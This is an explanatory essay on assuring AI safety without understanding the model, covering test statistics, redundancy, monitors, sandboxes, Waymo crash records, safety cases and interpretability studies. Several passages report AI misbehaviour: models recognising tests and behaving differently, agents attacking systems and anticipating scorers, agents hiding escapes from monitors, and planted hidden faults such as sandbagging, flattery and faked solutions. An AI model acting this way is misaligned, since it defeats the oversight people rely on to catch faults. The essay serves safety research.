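Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. Only 1,000 of the developer's 10,000 clean tests are then evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate in real use rises to 3 in 1,000, so a billion uses could produce 3 million failures. If the model recognised every test, the clean results would set no limit on the failure rate in real use.

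There is good evidence that current models think about whether and how people are testing them. Anthropic's newer models called the simulated incidents fake before doing serious harm in them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to guess how the scorer would judge them. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study that found this kind of reasoning "appears to draw on several overlapping processes, not a single mechanism". If so, developers probably can't get rid of it by suppressing one part of the model.

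None of this shows how often an ordinary safety test gives a different result because the model recognizes it as a test. A model may behave better than usual if it expects to be evaluated, or worse if it believes nothing around it is real. Anthropic's models broke into real companies partly because they believed they were in an exercise.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would help only if developers can detect when a model recognises a test. A model's chain of thought is the easiest place to look, but GPT-6 Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's. Testers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, as OpenAI did when it simulated Astra working on coding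 tasks from OpenAI's staff.

### Safety by design

In 2022, the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies calculate that someone who flew every day at that risk would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 27 million flights without a fatal accident to show a risk that low by testing alone. Engineers instead build aircraft from parts and safeguards they can check separately. They aim to keep risk, which combines how often harm occurs and how severe it is, below the level society tolerates.

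Developers can reduce risk by limiting a system's operational domain. A car that drives only on motorways, by day and in good weather, will meet fewer surprises, and its tests will resemble its use more closely. But it has to recognise when the weather has turned bad. If it does this with a neural network, the network's mistakes can leave the car driving outside its domain without anyone noticing.

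New things also appear inside the domain. The National Academies explain that a network may not notice that an object is new, because it learns only the features its training task requires. For example, a network that learned to tell apples from lemons by colour might mistake a red ball for an apple. No amount of training data guarantees that a network will notice every kind of novelty.

Engineers also use redundancy, such as fitting a car with lidar and radar as well as cameras. Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 pedestrian in a million. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that one detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, but they would need about 3 million to show directly that the pair misses fewer than 1 in a million.

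The saving depends entirely on the two detectors failing independently. If fog causes a tenth of the first detector's misses and always makes the second miss too, the pair will miss at least 1 pedestrian in 10,000, which is 100 times as many as multiplying their miss rates would give. Engineers can argue from physics that fog affects a camera and a radar differently, but it is much harder to argue that two neural networks trained on the same pictures will make different mistakes.

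Another safeguard is monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system that OpenAI introduced for its most capable models. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any readable reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A response that takes an hour can interrupt a campaign that lasts for days, like the one in AISI's tests, but is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

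The rule of three also shows why a staged release helps. After 10,000 uses without a failure, a developer who moves straight to a billion uses risks up to about 300,000 failures. If the developer moves only to 100,000 uses, the same failure rate would cause about 30. Each stage without a failure then justifies another tenfold expansion at about the same risk. Staged release works only for mistakes that people notice and can repair.

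### A simple checker for a model nobody understands

Engineers can sometimes set a firm limit on what a model does by putting a much simpler program between it and the machinery. Consider a warehouse robot whose neural network chooses how fast to drive. A separate program reads the distance to the nearest object ahead from a laser, and allows the chosen speed only if

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) < *d*

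where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, *a* is how hard they slow the robot, and *d* is the distance to the object. The left-hand side is the distance the robot needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre before the brakes act and 1 metre after. If a shelf is less than 2 metres away, the program overrides the network and brakes.

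The robot will therefore not hit a shelf straight ahead, whatever commands the network sends. An engineer can check this without knowing anything about the weights, but has to confirm, with ordinary engineering tests, that the laser detects the shelf, that the brakes work on a wet floor and that the network has no other route to the motor.

The guarantee is narrow. It doesn't cover a person who steps in front of the robot from the side, or the harm a safely stopped robot may cause by blocking a fire exit. A car on a public road faces many more such cases, which may be why Waymo's validation layer is based on AI. A checker that includes a neural network may be very useful, but its makers have to establish its error rate the same way they do for the model it checks.

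A general-purpose agent is even harder to check because much of the harm it can do has no simple measure like distance. A program can easily stop an agent from spending more than $200, which limits the customer's loss whatever the agent was trying to do. But no short formula can identify a deceptive email or a malicious code change. Tighter limits would prevent more harm, but they could also stop agents from reading email, writing code and using the internet, which is what people want them for.

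An agent can also look for ways around its limits, whereas the robot's network doesn't search for bugs in the braking program. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI puts the models inside several layers of isolation and has its strongest models try to break out. The network cut-off is a simple checker, and the attacks test it against the kind of opponent it is likely to face. These tests can't prove that a later, more capable model won't find a gap.

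### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo's record is the best example so far of showing that an AI system is safe without explaining its model. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes this comparison with human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
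| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo excludes motorways from the comparison and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report about 32% of them, but it doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Waymo counts every crash of the listed types that involved contact with one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

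The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the cars' true rate meant 9 such crashes on average, they would have had 3 or fewer only about 2% of the time, and 9 would still be 84% below the human figure.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but the data are public, and its researchers used the same approach in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). Independent support comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers. IIHS found that, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the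 kind that people would normally report to the police.

The second figure depends on judgment, because the researchers had to decide which minor bumps a human driver would have reported. It also varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

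Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is the right comparison for judging whether the cars make today's roads safer, but it doesn't show that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The data also can't be adjusted for time of day, and they come from cities with little snow.

Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small. Its total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a system that has killed nobody and hasn't changed, and Waymo pools the results of many versions of its software. By the rule of three, a new version that seriously injured people as often as human drivers do would have about a 5% chance of driving 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Less severe crashes would probably reveal the problem sooner.

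A good average can also hide a particular fault. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses and put children at risk, but because they hit no one, these events didn't add to the crash figures. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough in a safety case before each release, then uses the record to check that judgment. It doesn't claim that the record itself shows the cars are safe enough.

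Waymo's record is still strong evidence for the engineering reply. Waymo can count failures because its cars do one job in a limited domain, and most of their crashes are minor. A company whose agents do thousands of different jobs has no unit comparable to a mile, and often has no human failure rate to compare with.

### What standards ask for

Safety standards generally require companies to provide reasons and evidence. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example. It requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including claims about design decisions and tests. Its third edition, from 2023, added autonomous lorries. ISO 21448 covers accidents in which every part works as intended but the situation exceeds what the system can do, which fairly describes much of what went wrong in Tempe. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is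 specific to AI in road vehicles.

Learned components don't fit easily into this tradition. Engineers normally check software against a specification, but nobody can write down exactly what arrangement of pixels counts as a car. Some mathematical proofs show that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer, but they cover only narrow kinds of change and don't scale to large networks. The National Academies conclude that verification is "forced to rely on testing". They expect several techniques to become more important, including interpretability, estimates of a model's uncertainty, and monitoring during use.

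When a standard requires "explainability", the term may mean something much simpler than an account of the model's computation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates what operators need from what developers and investigators need. If a system recommends another runway, the pilot needs to know quickly that it detected a strong crosswind, and with what confidence. A display can provide that information even if nobody can answer an investigator who asks months later why the network misjudged the wind.

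### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers also write one before starting a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

Such a safety case can't include tests of the finished model, because the model doesn't exist yet. With no trials, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate. Developers can test smaller or earlier models, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. But an ability or tendency may first appear in the large run, so the safety case has to rely heavily on containing the model and noticing when something goes wrong.

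OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express lists several of the measures:

- Developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit flaws in them.
- The automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
- Models from partway through a run should attack the sandbox to reveal its weaknesses.
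- Developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

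As with two pedestrian detectors, the failure rates in a case like this can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox in 1 run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 50. With independent failures, an escape would go unnoticed once in 50,000 runs. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to disguise what it is doing, as some of the agents at Hugging Face tried to. The monitor could then miss far more than 1 escape in 50, and developers would have very few real escapes from which to measure the rate.

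OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if fully implemented, but wasn't sure they would be enough. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The reviewers and overseers it names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, so this is a weaker check than a regulator with the power to refuse.

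At the end of November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI chose that test because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

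## Does explaining the model make a system safer?

People can learn a good deal about a system's safety from tests, safeguards and records of use, even if nobody can explain its model. Explaining the model takes time and money that developers could spend on more tests. It is worth doing if it helps people find a fault, diagnose it, check a repair or step in before an accident. Philosophers have argued about whether it does, and several research groups have now run experiments on the question.

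### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that we should judge a medical algorithm as we judge a drug, by whether it works in trials. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium to steady moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. He also warned that explanations can do harm, because doctors have sometimes hurt patients by trusting a theory of why a treatment ought to work.

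Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that a model supports or makes decisions, so it is more like the doctor who prescribes a drug than like the drug itself. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she chose it, for instance because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't weaken London's argument much, because the doctor's reason is a track record, and a hospital can give the same reason for using a well-tested model.

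The comparison with drugs is weak in a different way, because lithium stays the same after a trial, whereas a company may replace its model every few months. Some models can also apparently recognise a test, which a drug can't do. A hospital that keeps one version of a narrow diagnostic tool and tests it on its own patients is close to London's case, but a company that releases a general-purpose agent is much further from it.

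Buijsman also discusses two arguments that explanations would be useless even if we had them. In the first, the philosopher Scott Robbins points out that an explanation helps only someone who knows which reasons for a decision are acceptable. He argues that people who know this could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. But people can often recognise good reasons without being able to list them in advance. For example, most of us can tell whether a driver braked for a sensible reason, even though very few of us could write a program that drives.

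Durán and Jongsma argue that explanations lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a program draws a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. We then need a reason to trust the program, and if that reason is another explanation, we need a reason to trust that one too. Buijsman answers that some methods describe part of a model's behaviour correctly by design. An experiment can also end the regress. When the bank removed the missed payments and reran its network, nobody needed a second tool to confirm the new score.

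Even a correct heatmap can mislead, because people read too much into it. If it highlights a shovel, viewers tend to conclude that the network recognised a shovel, although the network may have responded to a colour or a shape. Similarly, a highlighted tumour could reassure a doctor about a diagnosis that the network reached for other reasons.

### When to take a patient off a ventilator

For safety-critical work, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid explanations added afterwards and use models that people can read from the start, such as a short decision tree. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, cite her argument that explanations added afterwards "must be wrong", because one that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. This is a strong objection to any explanation that claims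 to copy a whole model, but it doesn't apply to an account of one decision, which can be exactly right without being able to replace the model.

Jia and colleagues' own study gives an idea of what can be lost by using a readable model. They used intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia.

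The best model, a convolutional neural network, would rank a patient who was ready above one who wasn't about 92% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, would do so 83% of the time, and a decision tree 81%. But three other hard-to-read methods, including a simpler neural network, did no better than logistic regression. Hard-to-read models are therefore not always more accurate, and developers have good reason to try the readable ones first.

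The team chose the convolutional network and used three methods to explain it. Each supported a different claim in their safety argument, whose main claim was that the network's predictions of readiness were timely:

| Method | Question | Claim it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Influential instances | Which training records pushed the network towards a wrong answer? | Training took account of the safety requirement |
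| Feature importance | Which facts about patients count most? | The predictions have a valid clinical basis |
| Counterfactuals | What would have to change for the network to give the other answer? | Small changes don't easily flip the answer |

The first method helped the team decide which patients to train on. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because staff had removed it too early. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and the two had nearly the same overall accuracy. They then picked a patient for whom the networks gave different predictions. The network trained with the failed removals wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to have the tube removed.

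To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one patient would change if a given training record counted for slightly more. This avoids retraining the network for every record. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from failed removals, and they decided to leave such patients out.

That is weak evidence for the decision because it concerns only one patient, and three records in 15 are suspicious only if failed removals made up much less than a fifth of the training data. Counting how often each network recommended removing the tube too early would have been a more direct test, and it could have been done without explaining the networks.

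The team learned more from feature importance. The highest scores went to the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, all of which fit clinical practice. The team could not have learned this from the network's accuracy. If the network had relied on some quirk of the database, test records from the same database would have had the same quirk, and the network would still have predicted them accurately.

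Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. A near-zero score doesn't prove that a feature has no effect, as Bilodeau and colleagues found with other attribution methods. The team could check by changing the ethnicity in the records and rerunning the network.

The counterfactuals concerned a 78-year-old woman. The network strongly predicted that she would still need the ventilator. A program searched for changes to her record that would reverse the prediction, and each set it found altered at least five of the 25 facts. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was robust in her case, but accepted that one patient couldn't show it was robust in general. The search may also have missed a smaller set of changes.

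A counterfactual only shows which changes to a patient's record would change the network's answer. All three changed records had a lower ventilator pressure setting, but turning down the pressure until the answer changes would not strengthen the woman's lungs. A doctor has to work out which changes reflect recovery.

Jia and colleagues conclude that these methods are valuable but can't assure safety alone. The methods describe what a model does, but deciding whether that is right takes clinical judgement. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the quality of an explanation. A hospital would still need good data, well-built software and often clinical trials. Nobody had yet used the network to treat patients, so the study shows where explanations fit into a safety case, but not that they prevented harm.

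### Searching for a hidden fault

Jia and colleagues knew what they wanted their network to do and which facts it should use. Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and others try to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward system. In the other, access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify which ones were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse than they could. The first result alone doesn't show which tools helped, and the teams can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

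Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They planted each of 14 behaviours in a language model in four ways, making 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviours. These included flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

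| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the agent's tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Results from a standard automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers after a push towards honesty in the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

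The three best tools all work from outside the model, and each used a helper model to write a wide variety of prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Members of the public may not be able to use them, because the techniques require control over how the model generates text.

Five tools read or altered the model's internal activity. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the most effective training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into named features, gave little overall benefit on any type of model.

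They did help with particular faults. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. When it used a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the fault in 8 of 16 runs. Two of the outside tools did better, with the agent finding the fault in 15 runs with each.

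Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this fault. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent then found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

Internal evidence also misled the agent. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. In other cases, the agent had the right clue but failed to use it. A sparse autoencoder found features about programming contests in the model that faked its coding solutions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault.

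These results count against the idea that looking inside a model is always the best way to find its faults. But they come from one small auditor, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better. Most of the internal tools also read the model's activity on 50 general prompts, so they may have missed behaviours that appear only in particular conversations. Faults that researchers plant with brief training may also differ from those that develop during a long training run.

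Internal methods look better when an investigator can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who gave an agent the difference between a model's internal activity before and after further training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. The OpenAI team that found the "toxic persona" feature could also compare the model with an earlier version. Developers always have the earlier version, so they can make this comparison routinely, but an outside auditor may not be able to.

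### Detecting a known fault without explaining it

A company that wants to detect a known problem, such as requests for help with a crime, needs a reliable detector more than an explanation. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple weighted sums that researchers fit to a model's activations. The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

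Other groups reached similar results:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to simpler methods brought no consistent gain. The autoencoders looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor data, until simple methods did about as well.
- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) covers a test of whether a model's activity reveals that a question has an answer. The best autoencoder features were right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, both gave mixed results.
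- Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

These results count against one way of explaining a model, but not against looking inside it, because a linear probe reads the same activations. A probe can flag a harmful request without explaining how the model would have answered it. An operator deciding whether to halt an agent may need only a warning, which is what OpenAI's live classifiers provide.

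*Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders by arguing that the negative results come from tasks where researchers named the concept in advance, while the positive ones come from tasks where they wanted to discover concepts they hadn't thought of. The distinction is sensible and fits the discovery of the toxic persona. But the auditing agent was also looking for something unknown, and autoencoders gave it little help overall. A list of features seems most useful to someone who has a symptom to explain or an earlier model to compare.

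After retraining a model, developers could also use its features to check whether the correction worked. If the toxic persona feature stayed active, for example, they would have a reason to keep testing even if the model's answers looked normal. If the feature became inactive, they still couldn't conclude that the fault was gone, because training can recreate a bad trait in another form.

### A display for the safety driver

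Some of the best evidence on how explanations affect the people who supervise a machine comes from a test-car study, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026). The study used a planner from the driverless car company Motional. The planner considers 146 possible paths, scores each one for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the highest-scoring one.

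The researchers added what they call a Concept-Wrapper Network. They removed the last layer of the planner, which did the scoring, and put two parts in its place:

path → probabilities of named concepts → score

The concepts include "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The new scoring layer receives only the concept probabilities, so these determine which path the car takes. The researchers also showed them to the safety driver on a screen. In simulation, the car drove about as well as before, with less than 1% difference on every measure.

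On a private track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed a high probability of "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place. In another case, the driver blamed a pickup zone for a stop, while the screen showed the nearby parked cars as the cause. When the driver moved the car away from them, it set off. For that case, the team used a simpler version in which the concepts did not affect the planner's choice, so the evidence for the explanation came from moving the car.

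The most important case involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver grew more cautious and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that nobody had configured the planner to receive data about cyclists. The planner had produced paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

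The display revealed a danger that a test recording only whether the car stopped would have missed. But the fault was in the planner's configuration, and a log of which component ordered the braking would also have revealed it. The same log could confirm that a repair had made the planner take account of cyclists. Checking only that the car stops couldn't confirm this, because the car also stopped before the repair.

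When the network reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time on average, and it almost never detected cyclists correctly. MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* nevertheless describes the results as "accurate, understandable explanations". Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the probabilities determine the path. The probabilities are faithful in this sense, but their labels can still mislead. A probability labelled "close to cyclist" may carry other information that the scoring layer has learned to use. This might explain how the car drives as well as before with such unreliable concepts.

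The researchers then showed replays of the three track events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public to test whether other people would benefit. After seeing the concepts, 8 of the 9 drivers and engineers and 27 of the 30 members of the public had a better idea of why the car had acted as it did. The display had already proved helpful for these events, so the result doesn't show how often it would help on an ordinary drive.

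A larger study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove while the network ran in the background. Some of the 100 participants saw the concepts, and the others saw information about the car's motion. In surprising situations, those who saw the concepts were better at predicting what the car would do, by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.01). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about 67% of the time. In unsurprising situations, seeing the concepts made no significant difference.

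The study measured understanding and prediction, not crashes or how quickly a driver takes over. Participants watching a paused recording have time to think about a concept, but a driver may have two seconds and should be looking at the road. The benefit to drivers also doesn't apply to driverless cars, although engineers might use the concepts to look for faults in them, which Kenny and colleagues propose but didn't test.

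Their method is a compromise between Rudin's readable models and explanations added afterwards. Researchers use similar designs, called concept bottlenecks, for medical images. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a new version that gives more accurate predictions and clearer explanations. These designs are easiest to use where experts can list the concepts that matter, and nobody has such a list for everything a general-purpose agent might do.

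### Failures that tests miss

Explanation adds least when failures are frequent, visible and minor. Waymo can count how often its cars hit poles before and after an update, and that count is better evidence of whether the update worked than any explanation of the damage score. Engineers may still save time by using an explanation to choose what to test next.

Explaining the model can do more for a narrow system's safety when the test data share a flaw with the training data. A hospital's model might learn that patients in a certain ward tend to be sicker, and do well on every test that uses the same hospital's records. A test at a second hospital would probably expose the mistake, but someone would have to arrange it first. A doctor who sees the ward near the top of a list of the model's important features can object before anyone uses the model.

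Backup systems also make it harder to judge the main system from test results, as the cyclist tests showed. The better the backup works, the less those results reveal. Testers can often solve this by recording what each component does, which is a system-level explanation. That is much harder when a single network does everything, as in an end-to-end car.

Testing is weakest when a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms, because more tests of the same kind produce the same misleading result. Evaluators could try to suppress the activity linked to recognising a test and see whether the model then behaves worse. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on work of this kind at Anthropic, where simple changes to a model's activations worked better than complex methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to understand models completely and now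 judges its methods by how well they perform on concrete safety tasks.

Such an experiment can reveal something that ordinary tests can't, even though it explains very little about the model. The results need careful interpretation, because changing a model's activity can also create new behaviour, like the false confessions in the auditing experiment. If the model behaves well after the change, the evaluators may have suppressed the wrong activity.

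People most want explanations to warn them of disasters that have never happened, because they can't wait for a record of failures. Nobody has shown that current methods can do this reliably. The auditing experiments come closest, but the researchers planted the faults themselves and could check every answer. An auditor who finds no faults in a new frontier model doesn't know whether it has none or the audit missed them.
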